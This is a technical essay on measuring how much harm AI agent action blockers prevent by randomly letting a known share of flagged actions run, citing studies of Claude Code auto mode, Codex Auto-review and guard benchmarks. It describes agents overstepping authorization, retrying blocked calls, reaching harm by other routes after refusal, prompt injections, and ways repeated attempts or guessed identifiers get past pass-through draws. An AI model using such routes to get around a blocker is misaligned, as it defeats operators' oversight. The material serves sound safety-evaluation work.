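# Estimating how much harm an action blocker prevents by letting a known share of flagged actions through

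## Why a blocker's own records cannot show what it prevented

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as an instruction to run a shell command or delete a file. The software executes the call and returns the result, and the model writes its next call. Coding agents can repeat this for hours with nobody watching the individual steps, and occasionally a call would do damage, such as by deleting a colleague's files or posting a password on a public site. Some developers therefore add a blocker, a system that checks the agent's proposed actions before they run and can refuse them.

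A blocker uses computing power and refuses some legitimate work, so its operators will want to know how much harm it prevents. They cannot work this out from its log, because the log records that an action was refused but not what the action would have done. One remedy is to let a small, randomly chosen share of the actions it would otherwise refuse run, measure the harm they do, and scale that up to the whole set.

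### Two blockers in use

Auto mode is a blocker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic built it because users accepted 93% of the prompts asking them to approve commands and file changes, and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides instead. File reads and edits inside the project run without its review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go first to a quick filter that leans toward blocking, and whatever it stops goes to a second stage that reasons before deciding. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. After a refusal, the agent is told to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a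 row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar blocker called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits its file changes and network access. Actions inside the sandbox need no review. When the agent asks to step outside, a separate reviewing agent approves or denies the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent must respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or asking the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven, after which the agent took a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask in three.

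### What the published figures count

Both companies publish error rates. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. The 17% is only nine actions, so with chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. How the 52 actions were selected probably matters more than chance. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had caught it, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. OpenAI's safety tests use synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in that set and 99.3% of the prompt injections, which are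 attacks that plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads.

Such miss rates depend heavily on the cases tested. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran both products on a benchmark whose requests deliberately leave unclear what the user has permitted. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). When they added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20% and 26% for Codex. Out-of-scope actions are also not always harmful. Three of those in the study changed nothing, including two attempts to restart services that did not exist.

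*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a cleaner experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that auto mode is more likely than the testers to catch such a command. But Anthropic supplied the commands, so the study doesn't show how often agents propose them, and none of the dangerous commands ran.

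The share of blocks that stop something dangerous depends heavily on that missing frequency. If the 0.4% and 17% figures are accurate and one action in 100 is dangerous, 10,000 actions produce 83 justified blocks and about 40 mistaken ones, so 68% of blocks stop something dangerous. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the same number of actions still produces about 40 mistaken blocks but, on average, less than one justified block, and the share drops to 2%.

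The number of blocks does not measure how much harm a blocker prevented, because it includes harmless actions. OpenAI's seven denials could have stopped seven disasters or seven routine network requests, and the snapshot does not distinguish between them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work", but a blocker that refused one action at random in every tenth session would produce the same number. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a blocker that enforces formally stated rules. On one benchmark, the blocker stopped 1,702 calls across two sets of guarded runs, while a replay of the unguarded runs found at least 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed something. The 33 is a minimum, and a refused agent may well try the same call several times, so the two numbers are not directly comparable and the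 first should not be used to estimate the second.

The same August article has the figures that come closest to real harm. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already selected for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

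However, nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random, and people who choose auto mode may work on different tasks or with less at stake. Both percentages are also shares of only the sessions that safety systems had already picked out. If serious harm were equally common in both modes, but the safety systems picked out 2.6 times as many auto mode sessions, most of them for trivial reasons, the percentages would be exactly as published. Finally, the comparison is with manual approval, so even a randomized version would not show how much harm auto mode prevents relative to having no blocker.

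### Two possible outcomes, one of them seen

Each proposed action $i$ has two possible outcomes, harm $Y_i(1)$ if it runs and harm $Y_i(0)$ if the blocker refuses it. The refusal prevents harm equal to $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, where the second term can be above zero because a refused agent may do the damage by another route. Only one of the two outcomes happens. If an agent proposes to delete a directory of old results and the blocker refuses, the directory survives, and nobody finds out whether it was a leftover copy or the only one. Somebody could investigate that one case, but it isn't practical to investigate thousands of refusals a month, many of them affecting systems that the operator cannot inspect.

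The same gap appears wherever one decision reveals an outcome and the other hides it, and researchers call it the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the standard examples. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the name to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and recalls meeting the problem as a student consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company's past records made it easy to assess a rule stricter than its loan officers, since every loan the rule would have refused had a repayment history, but not a looser rule, because the loans it would have added were never made. Having no blocker is the loosest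 possible rule, so records kept under a blocker lack the outcomes needed to judge what it prevented.

The actions a blocker allowed are a poor guide to the ones it refused, because a blocker that works at all sorts actions by how dangerous they look. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove a version of this for lending and hiring in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They show that a decision rule can look perfectly fair among accepted applicants and be unfair across the whole population. With no further assumptions, an analyst can only give bounds. In the case D'Amour works through, the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of cases that the existing system refused and the alternative would accept. When the alternative is no blocker, that share includes every blocked action, so a log of 7,000 blocks is consistent with any number of harmful actions from zero to 7,000.

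### Letting a few through at random

A random draw that lets some flagged actions run makes it possible to estimate the harm the blocker prevents. An action is flagged if the blocker would refuse it without the draw. The system makes a draw for each flagged action and lets it run with a small known probability $e$, called the pass-through probability. Flagged actions that run this way are called passed actions, and all the passed actions in a period make up the holdout. An action's features may determine $e$ but do not otherwise affect the draw. Flagged actions with the same $e$ therefore differ only by chance between those that ran and those that were blocked, so the harm done by the passed actions is a fair sample of the harm the blocked ones would have done.

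Suppose an agent service takes 10 million actions a month and its blocker flags 7,000 of them, the same proportion as in OpenAI's snapshot. Only that proportion comes from a published source, and the other figures are assumptions. If allowed, 1,400 of the flagged actions would do ordinary harm and another 7 would do severe harm. Severe cases are always counted separately because they would barely change the combined total but could easily matter more than the ordinary ones. The operator can also tell borderline flagged actions from clear ones, and lets the clear ones through less often.

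| Per month | Borderline | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Would do ordinary harm if allowed | 500 (10%) | 900 (45%) | 1,400 |
| Pass-through probability | 5% | 1% | |
| Passed actions, on average | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Passed actions that do ordinary harm, on average | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The operator never sees the second row and has to estimate it from the last. Each of the 25 harmful borderline actions that ran had a 1 in 20 chance of running, so together they represent 500. The 9 clear ones each had a 1 in 100 chance and represent 900, for a total of 1,400. This method, which statisticians call inverse propensity weighting, counts each passed action $1/e$ times, where $e$ is its chance of being let through. It requires a record of $e$ for every action. Someone with only the pooled holdout would find harm in 34 of 270 actions, apply that 12.6%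 to all 7,000, and estimate about 880 harmful actions. Actual monthly counts will differ from these averages, and with only 20 passed actions in the clear group, the estimate will vary a lot.

The last row also shows that about 34 actions a month do harm that the blocker would otherwise have prevented. Whether the estimate justifies that harm depends on what the operator does with it. Wei studies a similar problem, in which a simplified lender learns about its applicants only by accepting some of them. If the lender cares about its average return over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. If it discounts the future, the best policy is deterministic. The lender accepts as long as its estimate of the repayment rate stays above a cutoff, which becomes stricter as results accumulate. Once the estimate falls below the cutoff, the lender stops accepting and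 learns nothing more.

Some deployments already let flagged actions run, but they don't choose them at random. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a list of recently blocked actions that users can approve for a retry. The results of those retries are visible, but users presumably approve the actions they believe to be safe, so the harm rate among them would understate the rate among all blocked actions. An operator could instead switch off the blocker for a random 1% of accounts and compare them with the rest. This would also measure harm prevented, and it would capture what agents do after a refusal. However, it would expose those accounts to every dangerous action their agents proposed, whereas randomizing each flagged action separately lets the operator set $e$ lower where the danger looks greater.

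### The nearest published work

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the web, in December 2026, found no published case of a randomized pass-through holdout on an agent blocker, though companies may run them privately. Researchers mostly publish comparisons on test tasks, where it is safe to observe both outcomes. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares a coding agent with and without its guardrails on 100 tasks, and three reviewers classed the effect on each of 300 runs as beneficial, neutral or adverse. Because the tasks come from a benchmark, the totals do not carry over to a live service. Other fields have run randomized trials of decision aids. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial that randomized whether judges received an algorithm's risk assessment but left the bail decision to them, and finds that the assessment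 did not make their decisions more accurate.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, come closest to the question. They ask how much an agent's existing logs can establish about a change to its blocker. They find, as D'Amour did in lending, that an operator who logs under a permissive rule can replay stricter ones, but needs evidence beyond the log to evaluate a looser one. Their remedy is to save the state of the agent's environment and rerun the unresolved cases from it. In a sandbox, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to determine whether either of two proposed blockers was acceptable. Rerunning only the episodes that each blocker would have interrupted was enough for both, and took half the agent calls that they estimate a live test would have needed. Reruns harm nobody, which is a large advantage over a holdout. However, the restored environment must behave like the live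 one, which is hard to arrange when the action would have sent an email to a customer or changed another company's server.

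## Deciding what counts as harm prevented

Refusing flagged action $i$ prevents $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, the harm if the action runs minus the harm after a refusal. An operator's total for the month depends on which two situations the operator compares, what the agent does after a refusal, and whether the operator adds up harm over actions or whole tasks.

### Three totals

The comparison that bears on whether to have a blocker at all is between refusing every flagged action and refusing none. Over $n$ flagged actions it is

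$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \right].$$

A blocker with a holdout prevents somewhat less than this, because it refuses action $i$ only with probability $1 - e_i$. On average, the blocker as deployed prevents

$$\Delta_{\text{dep}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - e_i)\left[ Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \right].$$

The difference between the two is the harm that the holdout itself costs.

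A gross total, $\sum Y_i(1)$, is easier to estimate than either, because it can be estimated from the results of the passed actions alone. The 1,400 harmful actions in the invented service are such a total. It is wrong to use this total as a measure of harm prevented, because that means assuming nothing bad ever follows a refusal ($Y_i(0) = 0$).

To see how much this can matter, suppose that agents reach the same harm by another route after 10% of refusals of harmful actions, and that 1% of refusals of harmless actions lead to some other harm. Both rates are invented. If the blocker refused everything, the first rate would give 140 harms a month and the second 56, for a total of 196.

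| Total | Formula | Ordinary harms per month |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | $\sum Y_i(1)$ | 1,400 |
| Full blocking against no blocker | $\sum [Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$ | 1,204 |
| Blocker as deployed against no blocker | $\sum (1-e_i)[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$ | 1,176 |

Passed actions cause 34 harms here, but the holdout adds only 28, because some harm would have occurred even if those actions had been refused. The 5,600 harmless flagged actions add nothing to the gross total, but refusing them can only lower the other two totals. If refusing a harmless action led to harm 25% of the time, those harms would cancel the entire 1,400.

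Both outcomes must cover the same period and the same kinds of harm. If $Y_i(0)$ includes everything that goes wrong in the rest of the task, $Y_i(1)$ must too, even where a later action does the damage. Harm that would have happened either way then cancels out. An operator who counted everything that went wrong after refusals, but only the direct damage from passed actions, would underestimate how much harm the blocker prevents.

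### What agents do after a refusal

The agent often finds an acceptable alternative. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex does so after more than half of the denials inside OpenAI. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent without access to a tool for disabling the firewall configures the specific ports it needs instead. In a case like that, $Y(0)$ is probably close to zero, and the user still gets the work done.

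Agents also retry refused actions. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests with simulated customers, the blocker stopped 983 calls when it gave bare refusals, but these were attempts at only 620 distinct actions. When each refusal named the violated rule and gave a hint, it stopped 719 calls for 526 actions. Agents later carried out 34 of the refused actions properly after a bare refusal (5.5%) and 48 after an explained one (9.1%), for instance by first getting the customer's confirmation. Task success was 72.7% with no blocker, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explained ones. The difference in task success between the two kinds of refusal could be chance (p = 0.13), but the increase in properly completed actions probably isn't (p = 0.02).

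What happens after a block therefore depends on more than which actions the blocker refuses. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked call, or try other blocked calls, until they run out of budget with the task unfinished. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The operator is therefore also evaluating the wording of the refusal, the retry limit and the handover to a person. Changing any of these can change $Y(0)$ even if the list of flagged actions stays the same.

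Even ending the run doesn't guarantee that $Y(0)$ is zero. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tests agent software's controls for halting a run. In some current releases, a tool could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled, and a resumed run could repeat an earlier action.

Blocking can also keep harmless work from being finished. *TACT-Bench* (2026) includes 1,242 harmless episodes under a guard that enforces a written policy. The guard held up 322 calls that the user had authorized. It let 175 of them through later, after a step such as explicit confirmation, but never approved the other 147. Those 147 fell in 101 episodes, of which 100 failed. Under some guards, then, a mistaken block clearly isn't easy to recover from. Recovery may well be easy in auto mode, where Anthropic writes that a mistaken block leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another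 path.

The operator needs to decide in advance which consequences of unfinished work count as harm, and can record the rest separately as lost work. A report that arrives a day late probably isn't a harm, but a half-completed database migration could be worse than the action the blocker refused.

Mistaken refusals seem to disrupt the agent's task more than correct ones. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, gave an agent 14 tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's instructions. An unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without a guard and in 2 of 70 with one. The guard blocked few proposals, but the difference in what followed was large. In 12 of the 13 cases where it blocked an unauthorized proposal, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. In all nine cases where it blocked an authorized proposal, the agent failed to achieve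 the authorized outcome.

### Comparisons with and without a guard

Records from before a blocker existed cannot supply $Y(0)$. Ray (2026) proves this in *What Can Be Enforced?* by constructing two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and whose judges have identical error rates. After a refusal, one system ends safely and the other proposes a new violation, so no amount of unguarded data can distinguish them. A live service refuses about 6,730 of its 7,000 flagged actions each month and can follow up what happens next, so it has plenty of data on $Y(0)$.

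Several test-bench studies have run the same tasks with and without a guard. The informative cases are those where something went wrong in only one of the two runs.

| Study and outcome | Pairs | Only without the guard | Only with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, strict blocker: successful attacks | 389 | 34 | 5 |
| Ray, lighter blocker: successful attacks | 389 | 29 | 22 |
| *AgentGuard*: tasks with abnormal behavior | 100 | 41 | 3 |
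| Im, three gates: forbidden database writes | 540 | 21 | 15 |

Some of the harm that the guards appear to cause in the last column is probably due to chance, though Ray reads the column as proof that blocking an action can steer an agent into a different attack. Without any blocker, the same 389 pairs of task and attack produced 45 successful attacks in one set of runs and 38 in another. In the travel tasks, the lighter blocker refused nothing, yet nine attacks succeeded with it and eight without it. Comparing two unguarded runs would show how many one-sided cases to expect from chance. The strict blocker's 34 against 5 is far too lopsided for chance to explain, but the 22 new attacks under the lighter blocker may be only weak evidence about the effects of blocking.

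The strict blocker also refused 78% of all calls. Task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0% across 949 episodes. In the office-work tasks, it fell from 26.4% to 16.3% with no security benefit, because no attack there succeeded even without a blocker.

Unlike the others, *AgentGuard* adds instructions to the agent's context and does not refuse any actions itself. Its reviewers judged that it prevented a fault in 129 of 300 runs, caused a new fault in 7, and kept legitimate work from being done in 55. They could tell which runs had the extra instructions, which may have influenced their judgments.

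The forbidden writes in the table come from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), which tested airline and retail service agents with and without gates that check, correct or halt database changes. The 21 and 15 combine two domains and two models, and the gates had no statistically significant effect in any of the four groups. On one model's retail tasks, the gates turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, but this difference could still be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The traces show one way a gate could cause a failure. One gate rejected a valid order change five times because it read only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status was at character 950.

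### One draw per action or one per task

To keep the arithmetic simple, the invented service has at most one flagged action per task. Real tasks may well have several, and then the single-action differences no longer add up to the effect of having a blocker, because each difference measures the effect of one decision while the blocker stays on for the rest of the task.

The sum can be too high. Suppose an agent tries to delete a shared directory and, if refused, tries once more, and each attempt has a separate 5% chance of being let through. Letting the first attempt through adds 0.95 harms on average, since the retry had a 5% chance of succeeding anyway. Letting the retry through adds one harm, but only 95% of tasks reach the retry, so it contributes another 0.95. The sum is 1.9 harms per task, although each task would cause exactly one harm without a blocker.

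The estimate can also be far too low. Suppose a data leak takes three flagged steps, such as reading a credential, opening an outside connection and sending the file. The agent proposes each step whether or not the others are blocked, but harm follows only if all three run. Letting one step through makes a difference only if the random draws also let the other two through, which happens once in 400 tasks. The three contributions add up to 0.0075 harms per task, but the blocker prevents one per task.

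More data of the same kind would barely help in the second case, because the path that matters almost never occurs. Three independent draws at 5% all succeed with probability

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or once in 8,000 tasks. If the service's 5,000 borderline actions came in threes, they would make up about 1,667 tasks a month, and the operator would see one fully unblocked task roughly every five months. For clear actions, at 1% each, it would be one task in a million.

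Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, also point out that the gain from a whole policy is not in general the sum of its single-step effects. They randomize separately at every step, giving each tool call of a test agent an even chance of running directly or going to a stronger model for review, so a sequence of three calls goes entirely unreviewed one time in eight. To estimate the gain from a whole review policy, they add a statistical model of how the effect of a review varies with the situation. They checked nine policies by running each one directly, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval. This is encouraging, but the model was fitted to 2,280 runs with plenty of variety. At a pass-through probability of 5%, it would have very few unblocked sequences to fit, and the estimate would depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

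Making one draw per task is usually better. The system draws at the task's first flagged action and applies the result to every later flagged action in that task. With a 5% draw, about 83 of the 1,667 tasks show what happens when nothing is blocked. The formulas above still apply, with tasks in place of actions. $Y_j(1)$ is the harm in task $j$ if all its flagged actions may run, and $Y_j(0)$ is the harm if the blocker refuses them. The retried deletion and the three-step leak each count as one harm.

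The main drawback is that the blocker stops nothing in a passed task, even if the agent is following instructions planted by an attacker. The operator also has to set the probability of passing a task before knowing what its later actions will be. A task that opens with a borderline action may be passed at 5% and go on to a clearly harmful action, which a separate draw would have let through only 1% of the time. The operator could keep blocking certain actions even in passed tasks, but the estimate would then compare the full blocker with a reduced one, and the operator should state this when reporting it.

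Drawing once per task also leaves fewer independent units. In the example, the 83 passed tasks contain about 250 actions, as many as separate draws would pass on average, but actions in the same task tend to go wrong together. A standard approximation divides the number of actions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of actions per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With $m = 3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 250 actions give about as much information as 125 independent ones. Separate draws would not entirely avoid this problem, because outcomes within a task would still depend on one another. Sawarni and colleagues randomize every call but treat each completed run as a single observation when calculating margins of error.

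Separate draws are the right choice for deciding whether the blocker should stop refusing one kind of action while it stays on for everything else. In one of Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, reviewing calls that dealt with time and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). They looked at 49 groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this is more a lead to follow up than a result, but a whole-task draw would not have produced it.

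If the logs don't show clearly where tasks begin and end, sessions are the practical substitute. Sessions also capture some effects that carry over from one task to another. For example, auto mode hands over to a person after 20 refusals in a session, so refusals in one task can determine whether the next one continues without supervision. The unit should be large enough to contain the agent's usual responses to a refusal, but making it any larger reduces precision for little benefit. Within any unit, calls that the agent proposes together can share a random draw, as in one of Sawarni and colleagues' experiments.

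### Harm that crosses between tasks

All of this assumes that what happens in one task doesn't depend on the draw in another. Sawarni and colleagues make the same assumption about their runs, which is reasonable for benchmark runs that share nothing. But agents at work share things like code repositories and databases, so damage from one task can easily surface in a colleague's. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that deleted branches on a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that attempted migrations on a production database.

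Suppose a passed task deletes a branch that two other tasks need, and the blocker refused the flagged actions in both of those tasks. An operator who assigns harm to the task where it appears would record no harm after the pass and two harms after refusals. This makes $Y(1)$ too low and $Y(0)$ too high, so the blocker looks less useful than it is. Tracing each harm back to the action that caused it, as far as the logs allow, corrects this.

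Tracing doesn't help when the harm from one action depends on how many others the blocker stops. Suppose ten tasks in a month would each delete the same database table. Without a blocker, the first would delete it and the other nine would do no further harm. With a holdout, the table is normally still there when one of the ten is let through, so that task does the full damage and the weighted estimate comes to about ten harms instead of one. The estimate can also be too low. If one task exposes a password and another would misuse it, a small holdout will seldom let both through.

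An operator can deal with both problems by making one draw for everything that shares files or credentials, such as a repository or a customer account. But this greatly reduces the number of units again. If the 7,000 flagged actions came from 400 customers, a 5% draw would leave about 20 customers unprotected for the month, and the estimate would depend heavily on which 20. For most services, it is probably better to start with one draw per task and trace harm to its cause, using shared draws only where many agents work on the same system. Neither scheme contains harm that spreads outside the service, for example when someone uses a leaked password elsewhere.

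### Counting harms or adding up severity

$Y$ can be a count, in which every harm adds one, or a measure of severity such as repair cost. A count is easier to agree on, but it treats the loss of a scratch directory and the loss of a customer database as equal. In the evaluation by Trębacz and colleagues, for example, Auto-review scores 99.3% on prompt injections that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The score drops to 90.2% when they include destructive deletions and data tampering, but they explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because the actions weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A severity total would give most of those misses little weight, whereas a count includes each one in full.

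Counting can also hide improvements. Ray counts an episode as unsafe once, however many violations it contains, so a blocker that reduced an episode's violations from five to one would not improve the count. A count can instead overstate a guard's benefit if the faults it introduces are worse than those it prevents. AgentGuard prevented 129 faults and introduced 7, but if the new ones were on average 19 times as severe, the guard would have done more harm than good.

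Adding up severity requires deciding how many ordinary harms equal one severe harm, and people will disagree about the number. If an operator of the invented service sets it at 200, the 7 severe actions matter as much as the 1,400 others. A combined total would also vary widely depending on whether one of those 7 happened to be in the holdout. Reporting ordinary and severe harms separately lets readers choose their own number.

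## Making the random draw, recording it and following up the harm

To weight up the harm in a holdout, the operator has to know the exact chance that each flagged action had of running, so the steps of the draw have to come in a fixed order. Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, sets out an order for experiments whose probabilities change as data arrive. Adapted to a blocker, it goes as follows:

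1. The blocker scores the proposed action and decides whether it would refuse it.
2. If it would, the system computes the pass-through probability $e$ from the score and anything else already known.
3. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1. The action passes if the number is below $e$.
4. The system saves a record of the decision.
5. The action runs, or the blocker refuses it.

The record should be saved before the action runs. Otherwise, an action that is let through and wipes a disk could destroy its own record, and the holdout would lose its most harmful cases.

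In step 2, $e$ can depend on the score, the tool or the results of earlier months, but not on anything that happens after the draw. Suppose an engineer watches the passed actions and cancels the alarming ones. Those actions had no chance of running, although their records give $e$ as 5%, and the estimate leaves out the harm they would have done. The operator therefore has to exclude such actions before the draw. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. An operator with a rule like that would set $e$ to zero for those actions, and the holdout would provide no information about them.

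### What to record

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Unit's identifier | Task 48213 |
| Context | Copy of the user's request, the proposed command and the repository's status |
| Score | 0.62 |
| Blocker version | Model and threshold in use at the time |
| Pass-through probability $e$ | 0.05 |
| Decision without the draw | Refuse |
| Decision taken | Run |
| Later outcome | Ordinary harm, found on day 9 |

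*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes how the payments company Stripe let through a small random share of the payments that its fraud model would have blocked. Stripe kept a similar record of each payment, with an identifier, the score, the probability of letting the payment through, the model's original decision and the final decision. Without the original decision, a flagged action that was let through at random would look the same in the record as one that the blocker approved.

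The record should contain a copy of the context, not a link to it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes systems that stored references to database entries, which other processes then changed. An agent's surroundings also change quickly. For example, Claude Code's classifier receives a repository's current status before any command that could discard uncommitted work, and that status may be different a minute later.

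### Why the probability cannot wait

If an operator didn't save $e$, scoring the action again may not recover it, because the context may have changed, the blocker may have been updated, and a language model can give different scores to identical input. Randomness in the score is not a problem if the record contains the number used in the random draw. Saco's results explicitly allow for such randomness.

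A wrong $e$ can ruin the estimate. In one of Saco's simulations with 5,000 units, 95% intervals computed from the logged probabilities contained the true effect 95.5% of the time. When the analysis assumed a probability of 0.5 for every unit, the intervals contained the true effect 0.3% of the time, and the estimate averaged about 1.03 although the true effect was 0.05. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, log the exact probability as they serve each image and consider this the most important factor in getting offline estimates to track live results.

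If the probabilities have been lost, the operator can estimate them by rerunning the original blocker many times and counting how often it makes each choice. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) gives a test for these estimates. Among units where the reruns chose an option 5% of the time, about 5% should have actually received that option. This fallback only works if the operator still has the original blocker and context.

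Later decisions can also corrupt the record. Claude Code's users can approve a blocked action for a retry. If the retried action does harm, that harm followed a block and belongs in $Y(0)$. If the log lists the action as passed with $e = 5\%$, the estimator treats the harm as the result of a pass and multiplies it by 20. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a similar fault on news recommendations by overriding 10% of the logged choices without changing the probabilities. Performance estimated from the faulty data was off by a factor of three.

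### Repeated attempts

A 1% chance of passing is small only if the agent gets one draw. With a new draw for each of 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 0.63.$$

Auto mode's limits on refusals reduce the chance that an agent gets a flagged action through by retrying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being let through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3% after three attempts and 18% after twenty, the session limit. Over five sessions of twenty attempts, it rises to 63%. Retries also inflate the estimate of harm prevented. If the agent stops after its first success, and that success does one harm, counting each passed attempt 100 times gives an average estimate of 63 harms over the five sessions, when there was only one to prevent.

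The solution is to make one draw per unit and store the result. The system looks up that result whenever the agent tries again, so the chance of being let through stays at 1% however often it tries. Stripe similarly makes one decision for a whole payment session. The service, not the agent, should assign each unit's identifier, and the identifier should stay the same if the agent rewords the command or retries it in a new session.

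Agarwal and colleagues generate each random number from the event and application identifiers so they can reproduce any decision later. A blocker should also include a secret key, because otherwise an attacker who knew the formula could search for identifiers that pass. If the blocker lets 5% of flagged actions through, the attacker would need to try only about 20 identifiers.

Storing the random number itself is better than storing only the result, because the system can then compare the same number with the $e$ of each later action in the task. With a stored number of 0.03, borderline actions at 5% would run and clear ones at 1% would not. This makes drawing once per task less dangerous, but fewer tasks run entirely unblocked. A task does so with probability equal to the smallest $e$ among its flagged actions, so the analyst weights such a task by one over that value.

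### Hiding the draw from the agent and the grader

A flagged action that is let through should look to the agent exactly like an approved one, with the same kind of result after the same delay. If the agent learned that its task was in the holdout, it might become more careful or realize that later actions were also more likely to run. Either way, its behavior would no longer show what happens without a blocker. The agent will see refusals, but it doesn't need to know that some of them depend on chance, because knowing that would encourage it to retry.

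Whoever grades the harm should not see the blocker's score or the result of the draw. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that could inspect files and run code to check an agent's work. Adding one false sentence saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. Often the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the supposed expert. "The blocker rated this as clearly dangerous" also tells the grader about an earlier verdict, so it would probably inflate the harm recorded for actions with that rating, each of which counts 100 times in the estimate.

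Telling the grader to ignore the score may not be enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that low earlier scores lowered the ratings of seven out of eight models. They tested a warning in a numerical task, and it did not reduce the effect. The effect was much smaller for code review (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale) than for the other tasks (about 0.3), so it may also be smaller for agents' technical work, but withholding the score has no downside.

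The grader cannot be completely blinded, because the transcript of a refused task contains the refusal. The operator can remove the refusal messages and ask the grader to judge from the effects, such as which files changed and what data left the system. Mixing in some unflagged actions keeps the grader from assuming that every action in the queue was flagged.

### Waiting for harm to appear

Some harm takes time to appear. A colleague may notice a missing file the next day, but a leaked password can go unused for months. Manapat says cardholders may take up to two months to dispute a payment, so Stripe left a 60-day buffer before using the data.

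The follow-up window should start at the draw and be the same length for every unit. If an operator counted all the harm known by the end of the month, actions from the first day would have had weeks to show harm and those from the last day only hours. With a 30-day window, the figures for March are complete at the end of April. The operator should report the window's length with the estimate, because the estimate leaves out harm that surfaces later. A short window may also make the blocker look more effective than it is, since an agent that does the damage another way after a refusal may take longer to do it.

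The operator must also look equally hard for harm after passed and blocked actions. Closely investigating all 270 passed actions but relying on complaints for the 6,730 blocked ones can make a useless blocker look effective. Suppose harm follows 10% of actions in both groups. If investigation finds 90% of harms and complaints reveal 30%, the operator sees harm after 9% of passed actions and 3% of blocked ones, and concludes that the blocker prevents two thirds of the harm.

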